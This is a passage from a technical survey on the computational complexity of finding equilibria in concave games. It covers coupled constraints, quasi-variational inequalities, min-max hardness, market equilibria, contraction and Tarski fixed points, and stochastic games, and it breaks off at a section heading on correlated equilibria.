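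The imitation game shows that the problem is hard even when a player's own curvature is as large as the payoff range permits. This is stronger than the result from the modified bimatrix game, where the penalty can change a payoff by at most γ, which is tiny compared with the payoff range. In the imitation game scaled to payoffs between 0 and 1, moving from a best response at one corner of the cube to the opposite corner lowers the player's payoff by 1, the full range.

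At constant accuracy, the shape of the choice sets also matters. The search of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds approximate equilibria of bimatrix games in quasi-polynomial time by trying averages of a few of the n pure actions. *Lipschitz Continuity and Approximate Equilibria* extends the search to concave games with Lipschitz payoffs, averaging a few vertices of each choice set instead. It takes polynomial time if ε, the number of players, the Lipschitz constant and the size of the choice sets are all constant. But the search goes through lists of vertices, and the cube [0, 1]ⁿ has 2ⁿ vertices, compared with n for the set of mixed strategies over n actions.

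A PCP theorem for PPAD, such as the one listed in OpenAI's collection, would turn this difference into a hardness result. Under the circuit version of the theorem, it is PPAD-hard to satisfy all but a small constant fraction of the gates. Suppose x₁ and x₂ form an ε-approximate equilibrium of the imitation game with payoffs scaled to [0, 1]. The average squared difference between the coordinates of x₂ and M̃(x₂) is at most 4ε, so at most a 16ε/c² fraction of the gates have an error above c. For a small enough constant ε, finding such an equilibrium would therefore be PPAD-complete. Two-player concave games would then be harder than bimatrix games at constant accuracy, unless every problem in PPAD has a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

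## Constraints that depend on other players, 1952-2026

Finding an equilibrium of a two-player concave game is PPAD-hard even when each player chooses freely from a cube. In many applications, players also restrict each other's choices. For example, drivers share the capacity of a road, and a shopper's budget depends on prices. Finding an approximate equilibrium usually remains in PPAD with such constraints, but the constraints can create infinitely many equilibria or make an easy game hard.

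The two-firm game, with payoffs x₁(12 − x₁ − x₂) and x₂(12 − x₁ − x₂) and capacities of 6, can illustrate three cases:

- The firms have separate strategy sets. Each may produce anything from 0 to 6, and the only equilibrium is (4, 4).
- The firms share one constraint, as in Rosen's model. A regulator caps their total output at 6, and neither firm may exceed the cap. Every division of the 6 units is an equilibrium.
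- Each firm has its own constraint, as in Debreu's model. A licence lets firm 2 produce at most half as much as firm 1, while firm 1 may ignore this rule. The only equilibrium is (4.8, 2.4), where firm 2 would prefer to produce 3.6.

### Shared constraints and normalised equilibria

Under the cap, firm 1 may produce at most 6 − x₂. Without the cap it would produce 6 − x₂/2, which is at least as much, so it produces the maximum allowed. Firm 2 does the same. At (4, 2), for instance, firm 2 would like to produce more but the cap prevents it, and firm 1 has no reason to produce less.

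There are so many equilibria because the equilibrium conditions have more unknowns than equations. At each equilibrium, each firm has a shadow price, the amount it would pay per unit for a slightly higher cap. The two outputs and two shadow prices make four unknowns, but there are only three equations, one for each firm's optimum and one for the cap. With n players and one binding constraint, n − 1 degrees of freedom typically remain.

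Rosen removed this freedom by linking the shadow prices. In a normalised equilibrium with positive weights rᵢ, player i's shadow price is λ/rᵢ for a common number λ. When x₁ + x₂ = 6, the shadow prices are 6 − x₁ and 6 − x₂. Equal weights therefore give (3, 3), with both shadow prices equal to 3, and weights 2 and 1 give (4, 2), with shadow prices 2 and 4. If a regulator replaced the cap with a charge of 3 per unit for both firms, (3, 3) would be the only equilibrium.

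Rosen proved that a normalised equilibrium exists for any positive weights. It is unique if the game is diagonally strictly concave with those weights. With equal weights, the normalised equilibria are the fixed points of the map in Rosen's existence proof. They are also the solutions of the variational inequality G(x\*)·(x − x\*) ≥ 0 for all x in the shared set S. This inequality covers joint moves that neither firm can make alone, such as from (4, 2) to (3, 3), and so it excludes (4, 2).

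Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, point out a similar difference between two gradient methods. Suppose both firms take a small gradient step from (4, 2). If each then returns to the nearest output it may choose given the other's old output, both are back at (4, 2). If they instead return together to the nearest point of S, in a single projection, they move towards (3, 3).

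If G is monotone, the polynomial-time methods for variational inequalities still find an equilibrium when the players share a convex constraint set S. For concave games in general, the theorem of Papadimitriou and colleagues allows a shared set S, so finding an approximate equilibrium remains in PPAD.

### Quasi-variational inequalities

In Debreu's model, let Γᵢ(x₋ᵢ) be the set of choices available to player i, and let Q(x) be the product of these sets. If the payoffs are concave and differentiable, x\* is an equilibrium exactly when

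x\* ∈ Q(x\*) and G(x\*)·(x − x\*) ≥ 0 for all x in Q(x\*).

This is a quasi-variational inequality, which Alain Bensoussan and Jacques-Louis Lions introduced in the 1970s. The set of alternatives now depends on the solution. In the licence example, Q(x) = [0, 6] × [0, x₁/2]. At (4.8, 2.4), G is (0, −2.4), and no point of Q(4.8, 2.4) has a second coordinate above 2.4, so the inequality holds.

If the licence instead binds both firms, firm 1 must produce at least twice as much as firm 2, and every point (2t, t) with t between 2.4 and 3 is an equilibrium. At (6, 3), firm 1 would rather produce 4.5, but this would violate the licence.

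The first condition, x\* ∈ Q(x\*), means that x\* is a Kakutani fixed point of Q, and it doesn't involve payoffs. A correspondence with an extra vector w for the slopes covers both conditions. It maps (x, w) to all pairs (y, v) in which y minimises w·y over Q(x) and v = G(x). At a fixed point, w = G(x), so x lies in Q(x) and minimises G(x)·y over y ∈ Q(x), which means that x solves the quasi-variational inequality.

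In *On the Computational Complexity of Quasi-Variational Inequalities and Multi-Leader-Follower Games* (2024), Kapron and Samieefar proved that finding approximate solutions to quasi-variational inequalities is PPAD-complete. Their theorem also covers generalised quasi-variational inequalities, in which G(x) may be a set of vectors, as happens when payoffs have kinks. Separation oracles describe the convex sets Q(x), which must move at a bounded rate as x changes. Membership in PPAD follows from the Kakutani theorem and the robust Berge theorem of Papadimitriou and colleagues, and hardness follows from the hardness of computing ordinary Nash equilibria. In the full version, they accept a point x that is only close to Q(x), which suffices for their applications.

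Bernasconi and colleagues proved membership in PPAD for sets of the form A(x)y ≤ b(x), where the entries of A and b are Lipschitz functions of x. Such sets can still expand suddenly, and then there may be no solution. In the earlier game where Ann tries to match Bob, for example, Bob's constraint is st ≤ 0, where s is Ann's number and t is Bob's, and the coefficient s changes smoothly.

They therefore relax every inequality by a small ν > 0. If Bob only has to satisfy st ≤ 0.0001, the game has the equilibrium (0.01, 0.01). The relaxed sets are Hausdorff-Lipschitz with a constant proportional to 1/ν, so ν can be exponentially small.

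Coefficients that depend on other players' choices can also force irrational solutions. If the constraints require x = y and xy = 1/2, the only solution in the unit square is x = y = 1/√2. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues avoided this in their exact PPAD theorem by letting the other players' choices affect only the right-hand side b, as in the licence example.

### Leaders and followers

In a multi-leader-follower game, several leaders choose first, and the followers then play a game whose payoffs and constraints depend on the leaders' choices. For example, the leaders may be large electricity producers and the followers smaller firms. The leaders anticipate how the followers will react, but if the followers' game has several equilibria, two leaders may expect different ones.

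Jong-Shi Pang and Masao Fukushima showed in 2005 that such a game may have no equilibrium, even if the followers always have a single response. In one example, two leaders choose x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1], and a follower supplies whatever is missing from a total of 1, so y = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). Leader 1 receives −x₁/2 − y, and leader 2 receives x₂/2 + y.

Leader 1 always prefers x₁ = 1 − x₂. The follower's simple reaction makes leader 2's payoff non-concave. The payoff falls until x₂ reaches 1 − x₁ and then rises, so leader 2 always chooses 0 or 1. If x₂ = 0, leader 1 chooses 1, and leader 2 then switches to 1. If x₂ = 1, leader 1 chooses 0, and leader 2 then switches to 0.

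Pang and Fukushima proposed "remedial" models to guarantee a solution. These models replace the followers' equilibrium with its first-order conditions, then relax or restrict those conditions to deal with the non-convexity. Kapron and Samieefar translated such a model into a quasi-variational inequality and proved that finding an approximate remedial solution is PPAD-complete. The hardness proof uses a game in which two leaders play a bimatrix game and the followers have only one option. The theorem does not extend to equilibria of the original leader-follower game, which may not exist.

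### How constraints make zero-sum games hard

In a min-max problem, one player chooses x to minimise f(x, y) and the other chooses y to maximise it. If f is convex in x and concave in y, this is a concave zero-sum game. The game is monotone, and therefore easy to solve, when the players choose from separate sets or share a convex constraint. Bernasconi and colleagues proved that it becomes PPAD-hard when each player has their own constraint that depends on the other's choice, even if f is bilinear and all the constraints are linear.

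They start from a linear variational inequality on the cube, which is PPAD-hard even at constant accuracy. The task is to find z in [0, 1]^d such that (Dz + c)·(z′ − z) ≥ −ε for all z′ in the cube. In the game, both players choose points of this cube, and

f(x, y) = x·(Dy + c).

The minimiser may choose any x, but the maximiser must choose y = x. At an equilibrium, the minimiser therefore cannot reduce x·(Dx + c) by changing only the first x. This condition is the variational inequality with z = x.

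The imitation game for general concave games achieves the same effect by rewarding one player for copying the other. That doesn't work in a zero-sum game, because any reward for copying gives the opponent an equal incentive to avoid being copied. Here the constraint forces the maximiser to copy. The constraint is trivial to satisfy, since any pair (x, x) works, and G is monotone, so neither the constraint nor the payoffs are hard to handle alone. Their combination is PPAD-hard, so quasi-variational inequalities are hard even when G is monotone.

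### Nonconcave payoffs

Min-max problems in machine learning often have payoffs that are not concave in a player's own choice. Such games lie outside Rosen's and Debreu's theorems and may have no equilibrium without randomisation. For example, if f(x, y) = (x − y)² on the unit square, the minimiser's best choice is always x = y, but the maximiser can then do better by moving y away from x.

Theorists therefore look for local solutions, where neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. At (1/2, 1/2), the maximiser can gain 1/4 by moving to 0 or 1, but only 0.0001 by moving 0.01. Local solutions exist when δ is below √(2ε/L), where L is a Lipschitz constant of the gradient. A closely related task is to find an approximate fixed point of gradient descent-ascent, in which each player takes a gradient step to improve their own payoff. Checking these fixed points is easy,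 but checking a local solution can be coNP-hard.

Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis proved in 2021 that finding such fixed points is PPAD-complete if a shared convex constraint links the players and f is nonconvex-nonconcave, meaning that neither player's payoff has to be concave. They proved hardness by encoding a colouring problem related to Sperner's lemma, using the constraint to keep x and y close together.

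Bernasconi and colleagues replaced this construction with the explicit function

f(x, y) = (x − y)·(Dx + c)

and the shared constraint |xᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ Δ for every coordinate i. Since x and y are close, the minimiser wants to move in a direction close to −(Dx + c), and the maximiser wants to move in exactly that direction. The constraint may stop one of them. If xᵢ already exceeds yᵢ by Δ, the minimiser cannot increase xᵢ, but the maximiser can increase yᵢ. In each coordinate, at least one player can move in any direction that the cube allows. If neither can gain much, x therefore approximately solves the variational inequality for Dx + c.

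This f is linear in y but quadratic and generally nonconvex in x, so only the maximiser has a concave payoff. The proof could not use a bilinear f, because the problem with a shared convex constraint would then be easy.

The new proof also works for much shorter moves. If G is a Lipschitz constant of f, every point is a solution when δ ≤ ε/G, because such a short move cannot change f by more than ε. The 2021 theorem applied only when δ was larger than ε/G by a factor of order d³⁰. Bernasconi and colleagues reduced the factor to order √d. For d = 100, the factor fell from 10⁶⁰ to 10, ignoring constants.

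### Min-max problems on separate cubes

These proofs left open whether the problem stays hard when neither player's constraints depend on the other's choice. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proved that it does for smooth nonconvex-nonconcave functions on a product of two cubes, even if 1/ε and all the Lipschitz constants are polynomial in the dimension. An algorithm with running time polynomial in the dimension and 1/ε therefore exists only if P = PPAD. For pure minimisation, gradient descent achieves this running time.

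The proof encodes an instance of Pure-Circuit. Each wire has its own group of variables for both players. A wire carries 1 if the players' values for it are far apart and 0 if they are close together. When a gate should output 1, the payoff activates the function (x − y)·(Dx + c) on the output wire. At a solution, the players' values for that wire are then either far apart, as intended, or close together at a point that solves the variational inequality. Either outcome solves a PPAD-hard problem.

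This second possibility is unavoidable for functions that are zero whenever x = y, because Brouwer's theorem guarantees that they have a solution with x = y. The proof therefore makes these solutions hard to find.

The players also have an incentive to change a wire's value to influence later gates. To neutralise this, the construction gives each wire n copies and adds the term Mᵢ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖² for copy i. The numbers Mᵢ range over a grid from negative to positive, and for some copies Mᵢ nearly cancels the unwanted influence. For the other copies, one of the players wants to close the gap between xᵢ and yᵢ, and the gap shrinks like one over the remaining influence. The sum of all the gaps, and with it the unwanted influence, grows only like log n, while the range of the grid grows like n, so a polynomial number of copies is enough.

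The complexity of min-max problems thus depends on both the payoffs and the constraints:

| Payoff f(x, y), minimised over x and maximised over y | Separate sets | Shared convex constraint | A constraint for each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex in x, concave in y | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | PPAD-hard |
| Nonconvex in x, concave in y | Time polynomial in 1/ε | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |
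| Nonconvex in x, nonconcave in y | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |

The first row concerns equilibria of concave games, and the other two concern local solutions or fixed points of gradient descent-ascent.

*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) studies the case where each player has a single variable. It also lists results that followed the theorem for cubes. Two groups proved that finding approximate stationary points is PPAD-hard even for quadratic f, and another result shows that algorithms that can only evaluate f and its gradient need a number of queries exponential in the dimension.

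### Markets as games

Prices can create constraints that differ between players. In an exchange economy with n traders and d goods, each trader i starts with a bundle eᵢ. At prices p, trader i can afford any bundle x with non-negative entries and p·x ≤ p·eᵢ, and chooses one with the highest utility uᵢ(x). A Walrasian equilibrium, named after Léon Walras, consists of prices and a best affordable bundle for each trader such that total demand equals total supply.

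To turn the economy into a game, Arrow and Debreu added a player who sets the prices. This player chooses a vector p of non-negative prices that sum to 1 and maximises p·z, where z is total demand minus total supply. The traders' budget sets depend on the prices, but the traders do not restrict which prices the player can choose, so this is a game of Debreu's type.

For example, let trader A own 3 loaves and 1 cheese, and trader B 1 loaf and 1 cheese. Both have the utility √(x₁x₂), so each spends half their wealth on each good. At prices (1/2, 1/2), A has wealth 2 and B has wealth 1, and together they demand 3 loaves and 3 cheeses. The supply is 4 loaves and 2 cheeses, so z = (−1, 1), and the price player wants to raise the price of cheese. At prices (1/3, 2/3), A demands 2.5 loaves and 1.25 cheeses and B demands 1.5 loaves and 0.75 cheeses, so total demand equals supply.

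Traders who always want more spend all their wealth, so the value of excess demand, p·z, is zero. If some good were in excess demand, the price player could make p·z positive by putting all the weight on that good. Hence no good is in excess demand at an equilibrium of the game, and demand equals supply for every good with a positive price.

Papadimitriou and colleagues proved that finding an approximate Walrasian equilibrium is in PPAD when utilities are Lipschitz, increasing and concave and every trader starts with a positive amount of every good. In an approximate equilibrium, each trader's utility is within ε of the best they can afford, and total demand for each good is within a factor of 1 ± ε of supply. Their proof reduces the market to a Kakutani problem with two players, one who sets the prices and one who represents the traders' combined demand.

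The Kakutani problem requires a bound on how fast demand can change with prices. Papadimitriou and colleagues derive it from Hoffman bounds, which limit the distance from a point to the nearest solution of a system of linear inequalities to a constant times the amount by which the point violates the system. If prices change slightly, a bundle that was affordable exceeds the new budget by at most a small amount, so there is a bundle nearby that is affordable at the new prices.

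A direct argument for a single trader shows where positive endowments matter. Restrict bundles to a box of diameter R that contains the trader's endowment and has room for more than the total supply of every good. Let the trader own at least m of each good, and let prices move by δ. A previously affordable bundle x now exceeds the budget by at most Rδ. If it does exceed the budget, it costs more than m, so reducing every quantity in it by a fraction Rδ/m makes it affordable again. This moves x by at most R²δ/m, so the budget set is Hausdorff-Lipschitz with constant R²/m. This constant grows without limit as m approaches zero, and if m is zero, demand can jump, which Arrow and Debreu had to rule out.

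Restricting bundles to the box does not create false equilibria. If a trader preferred an affordable bundle outside the box, a small step towards it would also be an improvement, because concavity guarantees at least the corresponding weighted average of the two utilities. No trader holds more than the total supply in an equilibrium, so a small enough step stays inside the box.

Earlier membership proofs covered piecewise-linear utilities, for which a trader's best affordable bundle at given prices can be found by solving a linear program. For a general concave utility, optimisation may find the best bundle only approximately, but the Kakutani problem allows such errors. Earlier papers had proved PPAD-hardness for several special classes of concave utilities, so the new result supplied the missing upper bound.

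## Contractions, ordered games and unique equilibria, 1999-2026

The imitation game turns any map from a cube to itself into a concave game, which is why concave games are PPAD-hard. The game can be easier to solve if the map is a contraction, which brings every pair of points closer together, or is order-preserving, which means that no output falls when the inputs rise. Best responses can have either property even if the game is not monotone, so the methods for monotone games do not cover these cases.

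### Banach iteration and its cost

A map f is a contraction with gap γ > 0 if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 − γ)‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction f has exactly one fixed point. Each application of f multiplies the distance to that point by at most 1 − γ, so from any starting point, about (1/γ)·ln(1/ε) applications reduce the distance to a fraction ε of its initial value. With γ = 1/2, 20 applications reduce it a millionfold. With γ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which takes about a hundred bits to write, the same reduction can take more than 10³¹ applications.

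Suppose each player chooses a number from an interval and the payoffs have second derivatives. Away from the ends of the interval, the slope of player i's best response as xⱼ changes is

−(∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ) / (∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ²).

The best responses therefore contract in the maximum norm, which measures a vector by its largest absolute entry, if every payoff is strictly concave in the player's own choice and everywhere satisfies

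Σ_{j≠i} |∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ| ≤ (1 − γ)·|∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ²|.

In the two-firm game, the second derivatives are −1 across firms and −2 for a firm's own output, so each best response has slope −1/2, and γ = 1/2. With a third firm and the price 12 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃, each firm's cross derivatives add up to 2 in absolute value, so no positive γ works. If all three firms start at 0 and respond simultaneously, each produces 6, then 0, then 6, and never reaches the equilibrium output of 3. The game is still monotone, so cutting-plane methods solve it.

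Conversely, a game can have contracting best responses without being monotone. Suppose four players each choose a number in [0, 1], and player i receives −(xᵢ − 0.9mᵢ)², where mᵢ is the largest choice among the others. The best responses contract with γ = 0.1, and the only equilibrium is (0, 0, 0, 0). The negated pseudo-gradient G is zero there, so monotonicity would require G(x)·x ≥ 0 for every x. But at x = (1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6), G is (0.92, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) and G(x)·x = −0.16.

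If the 1 moves to each of the four positions in turn, the four weighted products add up to −0.16(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄), so at least one of them is negative. The game therefore fails Rosen's condition for every choice of weights.

### The Euclidean norm and even powers

If f contracts in the Euclidean norm, f(x) is closer to the fixed point x* than x is. So x* lies on f(x)'s side of the hyperplane halfway between x and f(x), and each evaluation of f gives a cut for the ellipsoid method. In 1999, Huang, Khachiyan and Sikorski used such a method to find ε-approximate fixed points in d dimensions with O(d log(1/ε)) evaluations, regardless of the contraction factor γ (cited in Soleymani and Farina, 2026, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*).

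For other norms, the points closer to f(x) than to x may not form a half-space. Daskalakis, Farina and Zhang (2026), in *Polynomial-time computation of ℓp-contraction fixed points for even p*, solved the case of the norm (Σ|xᵢ|^p)^(1/p) for every even p. They consider the function Q(x) = Σ(xᵢ − x*ᵢ)^p. Since f never increases Q and Q is convex,

∇Q(x)·(x − f(x)) ≥ 0 for all x.

For even p, ∇Q is a polynomial with about p unknown coefficients per coordinate, and this inequality is linear in them, so the ellipsoid method can search over the coefficients instead of over x*. Given a candidate G for ∇Q on a cube, bisecting each coordinate separately finds an x where G(x)·(x − y) is at most a tiny number for every y in the cube, including y = f(x). Evaluating f at this x gives the next cut. When no candidates remain, one of the evaluated points must be an approximate fixed point.

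The running time is polynomial in d, p and log(1/ε). The ℓ_p norm approaches the maximum norm as p grows, but Daskalakis and colleagues note that substituting it for the maximum norm would require p to be about log(d)/γ, which is exponentially large when γ is exponentially small.

### Few queries in the maximum norm

Xi Chen, Yuhao Li and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in *Computing a Fixed Point of Contraction Maps in Polynomial Queries* (2024) that O(k² log(1/ε)) evaluations are enough for a maximum-norm contraction in k dimensions. They later improved the bound to O(k log(1/ε)).

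The improved algorithm divides the cube around a query point x into 2k pyramids with their tips at x. The upper pyramid for coordinate i contains the points that differ from x most in that coordinate and lie above x there, and the lower pyramid contains those that lie below. If f(x)ᵢ ≥ xᵢ, the fixed point cannot be in the lower pyramid, because f(x) would then be at least as far from it as x is. Similarly, f(x)ᵢ ≤ xᵢ excludes the upper one. Each query therefore removes one pyramid from each opposite pair.

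The algorithm chooses a "balanced" x, for which opposite pyramids contain equal volumes of the remaining candidates. Every query then removes at least half of that volume. With k = 20 and ε = 10⁻⁶, about 400 halvings reduce the volume of the unit cube to that of a cube of side ε.

Chen, Li and Yannakakis prove that a balanced point exists by applying Brouwer's theorem to a map that moves each coordinate of x towards the heavier of its two pyramids. So the algorithm has to solve another fixed point problem before each query. Solving it by brute force may take (1/ε)^k steps, which is 10¹²⁰ in the example.

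Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026) show in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* that the balancing map never increases maximum-norm distances. An older method by Shellman and Sikorski can therefore find approximately balanced points, which reduces the total time to (k log(1/ε))^(O(k)).

Their decomposition theorem saves more by splitting the coordinates into two blocks. An outer solver searches over the second block. For each of its queries, an inner solver holds the second block fixed and finds an approximate fixed point in the first. The value of f there, restricted to the second block, is the answer to the outer query. These answers must be consistent with a single map that never increases distances. To ensure this, the inner solver keeps any two of its solutions no farther apart than their outer queries. In the maximum norm, each earlier solution therefore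 confines the new one to a box with sides parallel to the axes. Such boxes all share a point whenever every two of them overlap, so the inner solver can always meet the requirements.

Chen and colleagues report that Andrei Feodorov and Sebastian Haslebacher used the theorem to reduce the time to (k log(1/ε))^(O(√k)). They split the coordinates into about √k blocks of about √k coordinates each. Choosing the queries for a block then takes time exponential only in √k, and the total number of queries is the product of the numbers for the blocks.

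### Quasi-polynomial time

In October 2026, Soleymani and Farina reduced the time for d dimensions to (log(1/ε))^(O(log² d)), which is quasi-polynomial. Ignoring constants, if d is a million, the exponent log² d is about 400, compared with about 20,000 for the earlier bound's exponent, √d log d.

Their algorithm keeps a cube of side D that contains the fixed point. In each round, it picks one face from each pair of opposite faces and moves it inwards by D/8. It has to choose correctly only when the fixed point is within D/8 of one of the two faces, because otherwise moving either face keeps the point inside the cube.

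To choose, the algorithm splits the coordinates into two halves, those along the shorter sides of a box and those along the longer sides, and solves a smaller fixed point problem for each half, holding the other half at the centre. Comparing f with the combined solution suggests a choice, which is reliable only when the fixed point is extremely close to a face. The algorithm repeats this for several boxes and combines the suggested choices by a vote, using AdaBoost, a machine learning method that turns many weak rules into a strong one. Each level of the recursion halves the number of coordinates, so the recursion is about log₂ d levels deep.

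As of October, no polynomial-time algorithm was known for finding fixed points of maximum-norm contractions. The problem is harder in general for contractions in arbitrary metrics, and Daskalakis and colleagues cite a 2018 proof that this version is CLS-complete.

### Simple stochastic games

Anne Condon studied simple stochastic games in 1992. In these games, a token moves along the arrows of a graph. The players, Max and Min, each choose the next arrow at some of the vertices, and at the rest the next arrow is random. Max wins if the token reaches a target, and the value of a vertex is the probability that Max wins from there when both play optimally.

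For example, Max at vertex a can move to r or s, and Min at b can move to a or s. Chance moves the token from r to the target or b, and from s to the target or a dead end, each with probability 1/2. The values satisfy

a = max(r, s), b = min(a, s), r = (1 + b)/2, s = 1/2.

The solution is a = r = 3/4 and b = s = 1/2.

The right-hand sides of such equations never increase maximum-norm distances, but the equations may still have several solutions. For example, if two vertices lead only to each other, any common value solves their equations. Ending the game with a small probability at each move gives a contraction and hence a unique solution. But that probability may have to be exponentially small to leave the optimal choices unchanged, so Banach iteration can take exponentially many rounds.

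Soleymani and Farina's algorithm solves simple stochastic games exactly in quasi-polynomial time. It also approximates the values of Lloyd Shapley's more general stochastic games, where the players move simultaneously. OpenAI's October release contained quasi-polynomial algorithms for related games, but those algorithms rely on the value equations preserving order. Soleymani and Farina's algorithm does not need this property, so it applies to contractions in general.

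One game in OpenAI's release is the mean-payoff game, in which every arrow carries a reward from Min to Max, play never ends, and the long-run average reward decides the outcome. With chance vertices, it is equivalent to a simple stochastic game under polynomial-time reductions. In November, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gave an algorithm that takes N^(O(2^k)) operations for a graph of size N with k chance vertices, which is polynomial for any fixed k. It therefore solves mean-payoff games without chance vertices in polynomial time. Whether this was possible had been open for decades. Parity games, which engineers use to check programs against logical specifications, reduce to mean-payoff games without chance vertices, so they can also be solved in polynomial time.

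For games without chance, Lu and colleagues first discount future rewards. Their algorithm keeps one strategy for each player, and each round at least halves the gap between what the two strategies guarantee. The possible gaps fall into polynomially many ranges, each covering polynomially many halvings, so the number of rounds is polynomial regardless of the size of the rewards.

To eliminate a chance vertex, the algorithm replaces it with an end point of unknown value x and runs the solver for the smaller game with x as a symbol. Whenever the solver compares two quantities that involve x, the algorithm determines the result by a trial run with a particular number. Each elimination roughly squares the running time, which explains the 2^k in the exponent. When the number of chance vertices grows with the game, the best of these bounds is still quasi-polynomial.

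### Games with rising best responses

In a supermodular game, players want to raise their own choices when others raise theirs. If choices are single numbers and payoffs are smooth, the condition is ∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ≥ 0 for all j ≠ i. The stag hunt is an example, since a hunter gains more from hunting the stag when the other hunter is more likely to hunt it too.

The two-firm game has a cross derivative of −1, but replacing firm 2's output x₂ with its unused capacity, z = 6 − x₂, makes the game supermodular. Firm 1's best response is then (6 + z)/2 and firm 2's is z = x₁/2, so each rises with the other firm's choice. This reversal does not work for three firms, because at least two outputs would still be measured in the same direction.

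Alfred Tarski proved in 1955 that an order-preserving map of a complete lattice into itself has a least and a greatest fixed point. A complete lattice is an ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. One example is a grid with n points per side in k dimensions, where x is below y if no coordinate of x exceeds that of y. The theorem does not require convexity or continuity. Applying the map repeatedly from the lowest corner of the grid raises the coordinates until they reach the least fixed point, after at most about nk steps.

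Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries*, recall that finding a pure equilibrium of a supermodular game is computationally equivalent to finding a Tarski fixed point on a grid. In one dimension, binary search works: if f(x) > x, some fixed point lies above x. Extending this one coordinate at a time takes on the order of (log n)^k queries. Newer algorithms and lower bounds give the following numbers, up to factors that depend only on k:

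| Dimension k | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | log n |
| 2, 3 or 4 | (log n)² |
| 5 to 9 | Between (log n)² and (log n)³ |
| 10 | (log n)³ |
| 11 to 22 | Between (log n)³ and (log n)⁴ |

For k ≥ 3, Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound of O(5^k (log n)^⌈log₂ k⌉) queries and a lower bound whose exponent also grows like log k. The lower bound holds even for randomised algorithms and for maps with only one fixed point. It rules out algorithms whose query count is polynomial in k and log n, whereas such algorithms exist for maximum-norm contractions.

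An algorithm that reads the circuit for the map might avoid this bound, but Batziou, Hollender and colleagues proved in 2026 that a polynomial-time algorithm for Tarski fixed points would break cryptographic assumptions. This hardness result does not carry over to the value equations of simple stochastic games, because they preserve order and also define a contraction once the game can stop at every move.

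### Unique ends of lines

Fearnley, Gordon, Mehta and Savani introduced the class UEOPL ("unique end of potential line") for problems that have only one solution. Its model problem adds a potential to End-of-a-Line, so that every vertex has a value that rises along each arrow. The graph should have only one line, and its far end is the solution. The solver may instead prove that a second line exists, which keeps the problem total. UEOPL lies inside CLS.

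Soleymani and Farina cite a proof that finding fixed points of order-preserving maximum-norm contractions is in UEOPL. This gives a chain in which each problem reduces to the next:

parity games → mean-payoff games without chance → simple stochastic games → order-preserving contractions → the model problem of UEOPL

A fixed point can be hard to find even when it is unique. Chen and Deng's lower bound on the number of queries needed to find a Brouwer fixed point still holds when there is only one.

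### How hard is Rosen's class?

Rosen's diagonally strictly concave games have a unique equilibrium. Papadimitriou and colleagues asked how hard this equilibrium is to find and suspected that the problem is in CLS. The complexity depends first on whether the input includes the weights in Rosen's condition.

If the weights are known, rescaling the payoffs makes the game monotone and therefore solvable in polynomial time. Leon and colleagues showed that recognising monotone games is NP-hard, but an algorithm does not need to check the condition in advance. Daskalakis and colleagues describe a method that, for any G with a known Lipschitz constant, finds either an approximate solution of the variational inequality or two points where monotonicity fails. The total version of the problem is therefore also solvable in polynomial time.

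With unknown weights and separate choice sets, let zᵢ = rᵢx*ᵢ. Rosen's condition implies that

Σᵢ Gᵢ(x)·(rᵢxᵢ − zᵢ) ≥ 0 for all x.

This is linear in the unknowns r and z. The search that Anagnostides and colleagues use for harmonic games therefore also works for Rosen's class if suitable weights have polynomially many digits and the look-ahead step is short enough for the smallest weight allowed.

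Some games in Rosen's class need weights with many more digits. If the payoffs are −cx₁²/2 + x₁x₂ and −x₂²/2, Rosen's condition holds only when r₂/r₁ > 1/(4c). A circuit can produce c = 2^(−2^m) with about m multiplications, and the number of digits in the ratio is then exponential in m.

For approximate equilibria, a small penalty appears to remove this obstacle. The penalty subtracts γ‖xᵢ‖²/2 from each player's payoff, with γ small enough that no player's possible gain changes by more than ε/2. In the example, a ratio of 25 is sufficient for every c > 0 when γ = 0.01.

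In general, let L be a Lipschitz constant of G, and suppose player j's weight is M times player i's. Applying Rosen's condition to changes in these two players' choices alone shows that i's choice can affect j's slope at a rate of at most 3L/√M. When M is huge, this influence is so weak that the penalty would still outweigh it at a much smaller ratio. Sorting the players by weight and shrinking each huge ratio between neighbouring weights in turn leaves weights with polynomially many digits.

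If this outline holds up as a full proof, approximate equilibria in Rosen's class can be found in polynomial time even with unknown weights, as long as G is Lipschitz and the choice sets are separate. That would confirm a stronger form of the suspicion about CLS for these games. The argument does not cover shared constraints, under which the possible pairs (r, z) need not form a convex set.

The exact equilibrium can be hard to locate even when there is only one player and the payoff is strictly concave. On [0, 1], the payoff Ncx − cx²/2 is strictly concave for every c > 0. If N is a whole number, the maximum is at 1 when N is positive and at 0 otherwise. A short circuit can define an N that is too long to write down and a c small enough to keep the payoff bounded. Finding the maximiser to within 1/3 then shows whether N is positive, which solves PosSLP.

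## Correlated equilibria in concave games, 2008-2026

In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently. In 1974 Robert Aumann proposed a weaker concept, the correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator may coordinate them. Correlated equilibria are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria in normal-form games, so they seemed a possible way to avoid the hardness of concave games. In *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Anagnostides and colleagues ruled out much of this approach by proving that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in two-player concave games, if the output must be a short list of joint choices and the accuracy is high enough.

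### Recommendations from a mediator

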